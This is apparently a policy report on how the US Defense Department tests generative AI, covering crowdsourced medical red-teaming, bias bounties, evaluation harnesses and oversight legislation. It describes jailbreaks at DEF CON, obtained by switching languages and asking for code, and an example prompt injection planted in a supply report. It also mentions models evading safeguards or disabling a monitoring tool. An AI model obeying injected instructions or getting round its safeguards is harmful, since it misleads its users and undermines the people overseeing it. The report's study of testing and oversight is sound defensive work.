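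The CDAO does not appear to have published its own version of the scale. The scale and its test data would have been the most useful part of the project for an outside evaluator. An evaluator can easily adopt the advice to consider each use separately, but still has to decide what score is good enough.

### The final report and the task force's replacement

The public has only a three-page summary of the task force's final report. In July 2024 Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, said the report was due in August (DiNardo, 2024, *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'*). CDAO published the summary, *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), in December. It contains no test results, acceptable error rates or list of approved uses, and it does not mention the maturity model.

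The summary lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the problems restricting where the department could use generative AI. It recommends placing test teams inside pilot projects and assigns the CDAO to track new testing methods, with support from the operational test office, whose staff Hegseth cut five months later.

On December 11, 2024, the CDAO closed the task force a few months ahead of its 18-month schedule and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, was its partner. The cell's purpose was to find promising tools, test them quickly and spread the ones that worked. Its initial budget was about $100 million, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* breaks down as follows:

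| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Contracts for small and nontraditional businesses | $40 million |
| Four pilot projects, run in 90-day increments | $35 million |
| Computing power and "sandboxes" for development and testing | $20 million |
| Quick experiments with users | $5 million |

Officials described the change as the task force finishing its study and passing on the results. Plumb said in Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* that the recommendations were concrete enough to carry out. Some of the task force's leaders moved to the cell, which used the same 15 areas. Lugo said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* that nobody had "burned all the documents". Plumb also said that the pilots would include testing and that, in line with the task force's own principle, the required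 reliability would vary by use.

The less flattering interpretation is that evaluation gave way to adoption. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024) concluded that the CDAO had in effect declared the technology safe enough to deploy, although none of the safeguards was certain to work. These included closed networks, carefully chosen source documents and several models used to check one another. The budget partly supports this interpretation, because it funded testing as part of efforts to get tools into use, and no item went to a separate evaluator. A year later the department opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI tools, to almost its entire workforce, as DefenseScoop reported.

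However, the task force belonged to the office responsible for adoption, and Hicks's memo put accelerating projects first, so the department did not silence an independent evaluator. The stronger criticism is that the CDAO moved on to large pilots without showing that it had finished the scale for deciding which uses were acceptable. If the full report contains that scale and the results behind it, the officials' account is much more convincing. Publishing even the unclassified parts would help settle the matter.

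### Models without a list of uses

The task force could ask military units how they wanted to use a model, but an AI company cannot give a civilian regulator a complete list of uses because customers keep inventing new ones. NIST's draft guide to generative AI avoids the need for a list by covering risks that arise across many uses and industries. However, a regulator cannot use that approach to determine whether an 18 percent chance of an omission is tolerable.

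The use-by-use method works better for organizations that deploy a model. A hospital that uses one to summarize patient records knows what the summaries are for and who reads them. A health regulator could require the hospital to state which errors would harm patients, how often it expects them and who has time to check for them. The regulator could then test the model on that task, much as the CDAO's crowdsourced exercise tested chatbots for two military medical uses.

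A regulator overseeing the model's developer could test the model on a sample of common and high-risk uses and publish the list, so that customers could see which uses nobody had examined. Good results would not necessarily apply to those other uses. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) reports that models tend to do worse on tasks outside the evaluated set. It also cites evidence that larger models improved on benchmark tasks while hallucinating more on others.

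Deliberate misuse is the hardest case for this method, because no customer will list it as a use. Martell regarded easy checking as a sign of a safe use, but it also helps an attacker, who needs only one success. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to write a program that breaks into a network, while a model can write and automatically test one in ten minutes. By Johnson's formula, the attacker saves time if more than about 0.4 percent of attempts succeed. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time could therefore still be useful to this attacker, though it would be useless for summarizing intelligence.

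## Crowdsourced red-teaming of medical chatbots

In January 2024, while Task Force Lima was still sorting requests for generative AI, another part of the CDAO began inviting large groups to look for faults in chatbots. This work became the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. While most red teams consist of a few security specialists, a crowdsourced team may have hundreds of members, many of whom know little about attacking software but a lot about the model's intended job. In the program's best-known exercise, military clinicians and health care analysts tested three language models on two medical tasks, each much narrower than any of the task force's 15 areas.

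### The bias bounty

The CDAO took the format of its first exercise from bug bounties, in which an organization pays outsiders to report security flaws in its software. The Pentagon had offered such bounties since 2016. In July 2023, the CDAO asked companies to help it set up a bounty for finding bias in AI models, Edwards reported in *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program* (2023).

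The contest ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, with $24,000 in prize money from the Pentagon. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, judged the entries. Their rules, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), defined bias as a disproportionate effect on a group that federal law protects. Participants did not need to know how to code, according to MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty*.

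The winner described the contest in SecuringDev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. Participants typed prompts into a chat page connected to an open-source model and pressed a button to report a biased answer. Each prompt had to describe a plausible military use, such as choosing people from a roster for officer training. The first 35 participants with five valid findings advanced to compete for the money. If all 35 places filled, the qualifying round produced at least 175 valid findings. The winner submitted 150 findings over the whole contest, but not all of them were accepted. The CDAO does not appear to have published a total.

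The winner said the judging was inconsistent because the organizers started without a classification of bias. They rejected answers that called women "likely" to be caretakers at home, apparently because "likely" hedged the claim. They also rejected, without explanation, findings that Bugcrowd had already reproduced. Bugcrowd later listed a classification and a severity ranking in its work for the CDAO, and it now sells similar tests to companies and agencies.

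SecuringDev's best evidence came from repeating a prompt. In one test, the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. The odds of this happening by chance are about one in a billion, since there are ten ways to choose three people from five, though he calculated them as less than 0.06 percent. The result shows only that the model was not choosing at random. It might have preferred the people with the best records, or the first three on the list. A tester could check for sex bias by swapping the sexes, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the choices change. SecuringDev says he learned to vary one factor at a time, but he published no counts from those trials.

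The CDAO had said a second bounty would soon follow. A January 2025 Defense Department release mentions a bounty held "in the spring of 2024", which could be the second one or an imprecise date for the first.

### The medical exercise

The larger exercise took place in the fall of 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). An inventory that January had found more than 120 active AI projects in military medicine, so deciding what to trust was a practical problem. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, ran the exercise for the CDAO with the health agency and the office that manages the military's health record systems.

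More than 200 clinical providers and health care analysts took part. They tested the summarizing of clinical notes and a chatbot that gives medical advice, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a reprint of the January 2025 release. Participants were volunteers who wrote prompts that imitated real work but used fictional patients, a Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). For example, a nurse might have pasted in the invented record of a patient with a penicillin allergy, asked for a summary and reported that the allergy was missing.

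The organizers hid the names of the three models. This was sensible during the test, because participants who expect one company's model to be better may go easier on it. The spokesperson gave the same reason when DefenseScoop asked which models they were, but it is a poor reason for withholding the names after the test.

The exercise produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". The department described only one kind of finding, bias related to demographics, and gave no examples. It did not say how many findings came from each model or use, how serious they were, who judged them, or whether 20 people reporting the same fault counted as 20 findings. The word "potential" suggests that some were unconfirmed.

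The department also did not explain how it recorded the conversations. In 2023, Humane Intelligence had helped run a much larger public exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference. A platform built by Scale AI handled 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations there, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The organizers of the Pentagon exercise probably kept similar records, since the CDAO planned to make test datasets from it.

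### What clinicians notice

Two civilian exercises preceded the Pentagon's, and their organizers published the details that the Pentagon left out. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Chang, Farah and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. One of their invented patients had a C-section in her surgical history, and the model wrote that she had never been pregnant. Another was wearing compression devices to prevent blood clots. The note listed the devices only by an abbreviation, and the model wrote that nothing was being done to prevent clots. Both errors read smoothly, and a reader without medical training could easily miss them.

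The same exercise produced an example of demographic bias. When participants changed only a patient's race, the advice on counseling stressed empathy for White patients and, for Black patients, documentation in case of a lawsuit.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference workshop with 46 participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds. One group uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labeled "before" and "after" surgery, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reported a significant improvement. Another group told the model that it was a joint-replacement surgeon and described a patient whose pain probably came from a nerve or an inflamed bursa, and the model recommended a knee replacement. These participants asked the kind of question they might ask at work, rather than trying to trick a safety filter, and knew enough to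 see that the answer was wrong.

Hackers look for different things than doctors do. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. Most concerned ways around the model's safeguards, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). One participant got forbidden information about a biological attack by switching languages and asking for the answer as a computer program. A doctor treating patients would have little reason to try that, so 200 doctors could use a model for a week without finding the weakness.

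The same participant later won the prize for best single submission by getting OLMo to summarize laws that did not exist. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, he explains that he first tried common legal fallacies but had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong, while answers about invented laws were easy to check. He concluded that safety tests of legal advice need lawyers to choose the questions and judge the answers.

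A crowd is most useful before automated testing, when nobody yet knows what to check for. Automated tests can run thousands of prompts overnight and repeat each one 50 times, which a crowd won't do. A simple program can check that the word "penicillin" still appears in a summary. But to catch the C-section error, someone would have to think of checking for it in advance, or have a second model grade the answers and then confirm that its grades agree with clinicians' judgments.

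### Eight hundred findings out of how many?

The Pentagon's total works out to about four findings per participant, but it can't show how often any of the models failed. The missing figure is the number of attempts. In this invented example, the findings also add up to 800:

| Model | Findings | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 400 | 8,000 | 5% |
| B | 250 | 2,500 | 10% |
| C | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |

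Model A has the most findings and the lowest failure rate, because participants used it most. A similar thing happened at the workshop that Balazadeh and colleagues describe. Participants reported 18 faulty prompts for GPT-4o, twice as many as for any other model, largely because they preferred to use it. Two to four months later, the organizers tried the prompts on all the models. GPT-4o failed on 4 of the 14 prompts (29 percent) that participants had reported for other models. Each of the other models failed on between 52 and 73 percent of the prompts reported for models other than itself.

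Even that comparison is unfair, because the models faced different prompts. Many of the prompts reused on the weaker models had already succeeded against GPT-4o, while those reused on GPT-4o had succeeded against weaker models. The tester therefore needs to know the number of attempts and have a rule for choosing the prompts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a rule has to cover. It mainly covers attacks on a model's safeguards, but its argument applies equally to medical errors. A tester must define what counts as a failure, which population of prompts the test represents, and under what conditions people may try to cause a failure. Otherwise, comparing test results is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, and a larger sample would not fix the problem.

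Reviewers must also judge accurately. If they wrongly flag 5 percent of good summaries, a model that fails 2 percent of the time will appear to fail about 7 percent of the time. If they favor one model's style, the error will also differ between models.

Cash awards can further distort the count of failures. In 2024, the DEF CON organizers introduced $50 awards for interesting single failures, and participants began to mass-produce them. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying for single prompts that got around the safeguards and were requiring evidence of a general failure. They could check that evidence because the system had logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit ten bad answers and hide 990 good ones.

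Chang and colleagues came closer to a usable rate of inappropriate answers. They ran the same 376 prompts on four versions of ChatGPT, and six medically trained reviewers re-examined the answers. The share of inappropriate answers was 25.8 percent for GPT-3.5, 16.5 percent for GPT-4.0, 17.8 percent for GPT-4.0 with internet access and about 20 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4.0's advantage over GPT-3.5 is probably real, but its four-point difference from GPT-4o could easily be chance with this many prompts. These figures don't predict how often the models would fail in a clinic, because participants wrote the prompts to stress the models.

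The Pentagon had enough people to measure a more useful rate. After the volunteers had explored freely and found the main kinds of error, the organizers could have drawn 500 fictional notes that matched the usual mix of patients and given every note to all three models. At ten minutes per summary, checking all 1,500 would have taken 250 hours, or an hour and a quarter for each of 200 participants. A model with 25 bad summaries would have a failure rate of 5 percent, plus or minus about two percentage points. The organizers may have done something like this, but they have not published it.

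### The promised test data

The January 2025 release promised "benchmark datasets" for evaluating future vendors and tools. The CDAO was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises. Neither appears to have become public, and the CDAO does not appear to have announced another crowdsourced exercise in 2025 or 2026. It may have continued the work internally, but the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the department still lacked standardized safety benchmarks for AI and relied on ad hoc pilots.

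There is good reason to keep some of the prompts secret, since a company that has seen them can train its model to pass. This does not justify withholding the number of attempts, the definition of a finding or a sample of the prompts. The civilian organizers were more open. Chang and colleagues published their dataset, and the organizers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise put theirs on GitHub, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

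A vendor test made from red-team prompts is also biased against the model used in the exercise, because participants kept the prompts that had caused that model to fail. In the workshop's replication, prompts caused failures on the model on which participants had found them in 27 of 37 cases (73 percent), and on other models in 62 of 103 (60 percent). If one of the Pentagon's three models later competed for a contract against a newcomer, the newcomer would start with an advantage. About a quarter of the original failures also did not reappear on the same model within a few months, so a dataset from 2024 would need new prompts by now.

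### What the Pentagon added

The method was not new, and it requires no security clearance. The White House science office supported a 2023 event at DEF CON where 2,244 people tested eight models. Those models were also hard to compare, because some companies supplied research versions with little safety training and others supplied complete products with extra filters.

The Pentagon contributed a large number of professional users. The workshop had 18 participants with clinical backgrounds, while the military could invite people from across its own health system. The Pentagon also might buy the product. A university can publish a list of errors but has to rely on others to read it, whereas a buyer can refuse a model that omits allergies from summaries or require their inclusion in the contract.

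It is unclear whether the military used this power. *A researcher talked a clinical AI out of its own rules*, an unsigned newsletter, reports that military hospitals began phasing in AI tools that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note in February, apparently of 2026, after a trial at four facilities. The newsletter treats this as the same task the volunteers had tested, but drafting a note from a conversation also depends on recognizing the patient's speech correctly. Nothing public shows whether the 800 findings affected the choice of tool or how the hospitals tested it.

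The Department of Veterans Affairs could probably repeat the exercise with little help from the Pentagon. It has its own clinicians and hospitals, buys its own software, and already works with the military health system on AI. It could also publish the results to help civilian hospitals choose among the same models.

Crowdsourcing would be less useful to CAISI, whose main concern is abilities that threaten national security. Hundreds of volunteers can safely write prompts about fictional patients, but if they were asking about biological weapons, the organizers would have to vet every participant and restrict who saw the answers. Those restrictions would soon leave only a small team of specialists, which the crowd was meant to replace.

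## Testing commercial models for the Pentagon's own use

The medical exercise tested three models once. The Pentagon offers commercial chatbots to nearly its whole workforce, so it has to test again whenever a company releases a new version, and it cannot call in 200 clinicians each time. The CDAO had already been building reusable test software, although most of it was for models that interpret images.

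### From image models to language models

The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) program produces open-source libraries, packages of code that anyone can download and reuse. A tester could use them to check the quality of the drone classifier's test pictures, add haze or blur, and measure how far recall falls. Other tools attack the classifier, and some of these came from DARPA's GARD research program. The libraries share a format, so the tester can switch to a different classifier without rewriting the test. The CDAO has also published test frameworks that cover the model alone, the larger system around it, and the people who use it.

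The frameworks are easier than the libraries to apply to a chatbot, because it is harder for a program to score a summary than to count correct labels.

In February 2024, the CDAO hired Scale AI, whose platform had handled the conversations at DEF CON the year before, to build tests for language models under a one-year contract. The CDAO planned to have people in the department write questions and answers about military work, and to withhold this material from the companies whose models it would test. Scale AI also sold training data to AI developers, so the CDAO might eventually use the tests on models from some of Scale AI's other customers. The CDAO does not appear to have published the tests or any scores.

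Civilian benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, were no substitute for tests of military tasks. A model that does well on law exams may still be poor at working out which battalion will run out of fuel first. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, but argues that the Pentagon needs many more tests designed for military decisions.

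### How an evaluation harness works

On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a set of government benchmarks and an "evaluation harness", software that gives different models the same tasks under the same conditions and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes much of the solicitation for the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT. The agencies wanted to use the harness in many programs and on unclassified, classified and isolated networks.

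Suppose the Army wants a model to read the day's reports from its supply units and list whatever is running short. The harness first needs an adapter, a piece of code that translates a standard request into the format each company's model accepts and translates the answer back. A badly written adapter can make the comparison unfair. If it cuts off one model's answers after 300 words, for example, that model will seem to miss shortages it would have listed.

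The next component is the task set. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the companies had to propose a way to identify the abilities a mission requires and break them into measurable tasks. For the supply reports, the tasks might be finding each shortage, matching it to the right unit and ranking it by urgency. Experts would then write, say, 400 batches of fictional reports and an answer key. The solicitation also called for baselines from open models, which anyone can download. If a free model gets 390 of the 400 batches right, the test is too easy to help a buyer choose between expensive ones.

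The harness runs every batch and compares the answers with the key. Suppose model A gets 340 batches right (85 percent) and model B gets 352 (88 percent). They disagree on 60 batches, with B right on 36 of them and A on 24. The standard error of the difference is √(60 − 12²/400)/400, or about 1.9 percentage points, so B's lead is three points, plus or minus 3.8. The models could easily be equally good. With the same pattern of answers, the Army would need about 640 batches to shrink the margin of error to three points.

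The agencies also wanted the harness to simulate network failures, which it could do by delaying or discarding some of the messages between the model and the databases it consults. Suppose a task requires 12 database requests, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting lost. Without retries, all 12 succeed 0.95¹² of the time, or about 54 percent. If the software retries each lost request once, the figure rises to about 97 percent. The model is the same in both cases, so a buyer who looked only at the final score could blame the model for a fault in the surrounding software. Testers should also check whether the model reports that data are missing or produces a made-up figure for the fuel.

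For automated red-teaming, the harness inserts attacks into the tasks. One such attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a supply report might contain an instruction to ignore the other reports and list no shortages. A program can try thousands of wordings overnight, and a second model can write new ones based on those that almost worked. The solicitation also called for benchmarks that resist gaming, which in practice means keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly.

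The solicitation's most demanding requirement was that the harness compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together, measuring workload and ease of use as well as mission performance. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the agencies wanted to know whether the team did better than either would alone. Suppose 100 batches each contain one urgent shortage. Officers alone find 80, and the model alone finds 90. Working together, the officers correct 4 of the model's 10 mistakes but wrongly overrule 9 of its 90 correct answers, so the team finds 85, more than the officers alone but fewer than the model alone. The Army could respond by changing the training or the screen layout, though it might still want an officer in charge for reasons unrelated to the score.

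Finally, the harness reruns the tests when a new version of a model arrives and reports the results in a form officials can act on. The agencies asked bidders to define a good score, which the CDAO's unpublished maturity model was also supposed to do.

A civilian tester such as CAISI could reuse most of this software. It could keep the adapters, the scoring program and the reports, and replace the supply tasks with tests of whether a model can break into a replica network. CAISI would need to put more effort into elicitation, because a buyer mostly cares how a model performs in ordinary use, while CAISI wants to know the most the model can do. Human trials would be the slowest part to repeat, because they need officers as well as software.

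Even fairness is hard to define. The solicitation required a test with "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Using identical prompts may not meet that standard, because a prompt written for one company's model may work badly with another's. The alternative, giving each model's testers the same number of hours to find prompts that work, measures ability better, but the results then depend partly on the testers' skill.

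### Twenty-five power users

The Pentagon ran into this problem in a simpler comparison that began in early March 2026, days after it moved to drop Anthropic as a supplier. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, describes how 25 "power users" in five theater commands, who already used the department's AI tools heavily, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. A senior official said the models responded differently to the same prompts and that varying the prompts had helped get the best results from them.

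The official would not disclose any measurements or rankings but said the department might publish the final evaluation. If the result was a count of preferences, 25 people are too few to show which model is more popular unless the vote is lopsided. If each person chose between two equally popular models, a split of 15 to 10 or wider would still occur about 42 percent of the time. The winner would need at least 18 votes to bring that chance below 5 percent.

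Heavy users can say which tool saves them effort and which they would stop using, but they are less reliable judges of accuracy. The group was also unrepresentative of the workforce, most of whom had much less practice at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

### What the security testing covered

The Pentagon began buying access to frontier models on a large scale in 2025, through contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that each had a ceiling of $200 million. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that first offered Google's Gemini. More than three million people were eligible to use the portal, and it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

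OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, nearly nine months after officials said both would soon follow Gemini. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports "months of security testing" before the department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work.

One result of the testing is public. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three companies' models had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. The CDAO describes the portal's tools as "certified safe for Controlled Unclassified Information".

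"Safe" has a narrow meaning in that description. Suppose a clerk pastes in a list of soldiers' medical appointments and asks for a summary. Impact Level 5 authorization concerns whether the cloud service protects the list from people who should not see it. It does not cover whether the summary omits half the appointments, or whether the model would follow an instruction hidden in a document the clerk pasted in.

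The department has not said who tested the models, which attacks the testers tried, how often the models gave false answers, or what score would have kept a model off the portal. It also has not said how much of the testing it repeats when a company updates its model. Testers may have examined all of this, but a civilian agency that wanted to rely on the Pentagon's approval would have evidence only about data protection.

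Some outside experts doubted the models were ready. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military uses. According to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she based this on public information and evaluation results. Her argument is more persuasive for targeting than for routine tasks such as filling in travel forms, and the models have changed since then. The department could respond by publishing results for particular uses.

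### The argument for speed

Defense Secretary Hegseth thought the department was already too slow. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and data-sharing rules. It orders the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute.

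Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, which the armed force that learns faster will win. He said commercial models improve so quickly that using a version several months old puts troops at a disadvantage. He also expected the department to learn more by giving operators the tools and collecting feedback within days than by planning centrally. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

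Slow vetting can leave users with old models. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, said in May that he expected Anthropic's rivals to release models with similar capabilities every month or two. If a company releases a model every 60 days and vetting takes 45, users have the newest version only a quarter of the time. If vetting takes longer than 60 days, they never have it. Delay can also reduce safety, for example when the new version fixes a weakness that attackers are already exploiting.

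However, the memo does not estimate either of the risks it compares, and their balance depends on how the model is used. A bad draft or a month's wait for a better drafting tool is inconvenient, but people could die if a better targeting tool arrives a month late or if a model confuses an ambulance with a truck. A single 30-day target for both tools makes little sense unless testers can concentrate their time on the targeting tool.

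The measurements that Hegseth ordered also emphasize adoption. The CDAO must track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects missions. Only the last measurement could reveal that a popular tool is giving bad advice.

A good test harness would ease the conflict between speed and testing, since it could run thousands of tasks within hours of a model's release. Human trials and the search for new attacks would take longer. The department could begin with low-risk uses while that work continued, but the waiver board makes it easy to skip whatever is unfinished. The board cannot waive the operational test director's statutory duties, although it can apparently waive much of the department's own test policy.

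### Three people for ten posts

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished.

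GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, also examines the council that coordinates this work across the department. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit, which was meant to help people assess AI. The council has since resumed meeting but still has no charter. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write one and to address the staffing problem.

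GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment and three did not know whether there would be any. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Ten uses cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February, and GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. The staffing figure is stronger evidence of a problem. The division fell behind just as the number of users grew from almost none to well over a million, though other test offices may have done some of its work.

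### The deadlines that Congress set

Congress responded to similar concerns in the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. The main provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team led by the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and documentation requirements. The amount of assessment must depend on the risk of the use, as Task Force Lima had recommended.

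The team was due by June 1, 2026, the framework is due a year later, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. Under the January strategy, new models should reach users within 30 days of release, so the department could adopt and retire many models before it has to assess any of them under the framework.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) criticize the slow schedule and undefined terms such as "governance structures". They find it partly sensible that Congress set no minimum scores, since a number written into law could soon be out of date. They are more concerned about the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil has about 3,400 times that many, but an experimental tool that helps 40 officers choose targets would fall outside the definition, even though its mistakes could matter much more.

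The law also requires many officials to have representatives on the team, including those responsible for technology and for buying weapons. The operational test director, whose office had just lost most of its staff, is not among them. The defense secretary can add others, and adding a representative of the test director would give the team at least one member whose job does not depend on getting AI into use.

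The framework must include procedures for accepting assessments by other federal agencies, which could help civilian testers directly. If CAISI tested a model's resistance to prompt injection, the Pentagon could use the result and spend its own time on military tasks. The two agencies would first have to agree on what they were measuring, which would also make it easier for CAISI to use the Pentagon's results.

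AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) separately requires a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must cover prompt injection, model theft and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and set standards for testing and auditing. It was due in mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress on existing practices was due by August 31, the day ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal. Publishing the unclassified parts of that report would be an easy way to explain what the security testing involved.

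### What a contract can buy

CAISI needs a company's consent to test a model without its public safety filters, but the Pentagon can make the same access a condition of purchase. It could require a copy of the model on government servers, two weeks' notice of any change, records of past safety failures, and permission for a red team to attack the model. If the company breaks the agreement, the department can withhold payment or buy from someone else.

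In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Testers could have more control over model versions and records on these networks than on a public website. Whether they may examine a model's parameters or training data still depends on the contract.

The government often fails to use this advantage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons about contract terms such as data rights and testing requirements, so a contracting officer who had negotiated good access to a model had no regular way to share the wording. Many agencies also buy AI as a service, in which the company runs the model and supplies the outputs. The buyer may then know little more about the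 model than an ordinary customer does. In a response to GAO's survey quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force official complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would set some common terms. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, gives its deadlines:

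| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The defense secretary issues reporting rules | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| A company certifies that its information is accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| A company reports a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| A company reports a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior | 7 days after discovering that it is material |

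Companies would also have to disclose who has access to their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run the model without the company's controls. They would have to describe cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. CAISI would benefit from the same information, which outsiders can rarely discover by testing a finished product.

The bill relies on the companies' own reports, and the seven-day period begins only when a company discovers that a problem is material. If an engineer sees a model disable a monitoring tool but the company takes a month to decide that the incident is material, the report could arrive five weeks after the incident. The Pentagon could reduce such delays by listing events that always count as material, and it could use its own tests to check the reports.

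The larger weakness is that a company without a large Pentagon contract would not have this duty, however capable its model. In May 2026, when the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, some experts thought Anthropic's Mythos was far ahead of its competitors. A reporting system based on purchases could therefore have missed the model that civilian officials most wanted to know about.

### The dispute with Anthropic

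Anthropic wanted its contract to ban the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. The Pentagon insisted on using the models it bought for any purpose its leaders considered lawful. In late February 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. At the time, the military was relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude models in the Maven Smart System, a digital command platform, for operations against Iran.

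The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis. Elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and an unelected company should not have a veto. A commander cannot pause an operation to ask a supplier how it interprets its contract. Michael argued that Anthropic's ideological stance might be incompatible with the department's mandate and that the department could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

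In the company's favor, suppliers can ordinarily decide what to sell and on what terms. The law may lag behind a technology that can cheaply examine millions of people's messages, and a developer may know better than its customer how unreliable a model would be in a weapon. The Pentagon could have declined the terms and bought from a competitor without labeling the company a risk. In August, a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the department's related actions were "illegal and baseless". The litigation continued, and in October Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear a challenge to the designation, according to Bot Mutiny.

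Whoever is right about the contract, the episode is a reason to be cautious about relying on the Pentagon's judgments about models. The Star attributes the "supply-chain risk" designation to Anthropic's insistence on guardrails. But the term sounds like the finding of a security test, so a hospital or a foreign government might reasonably have read it as evidence that Claude was insecure. Anthropic said the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, far more than its contract was worth.

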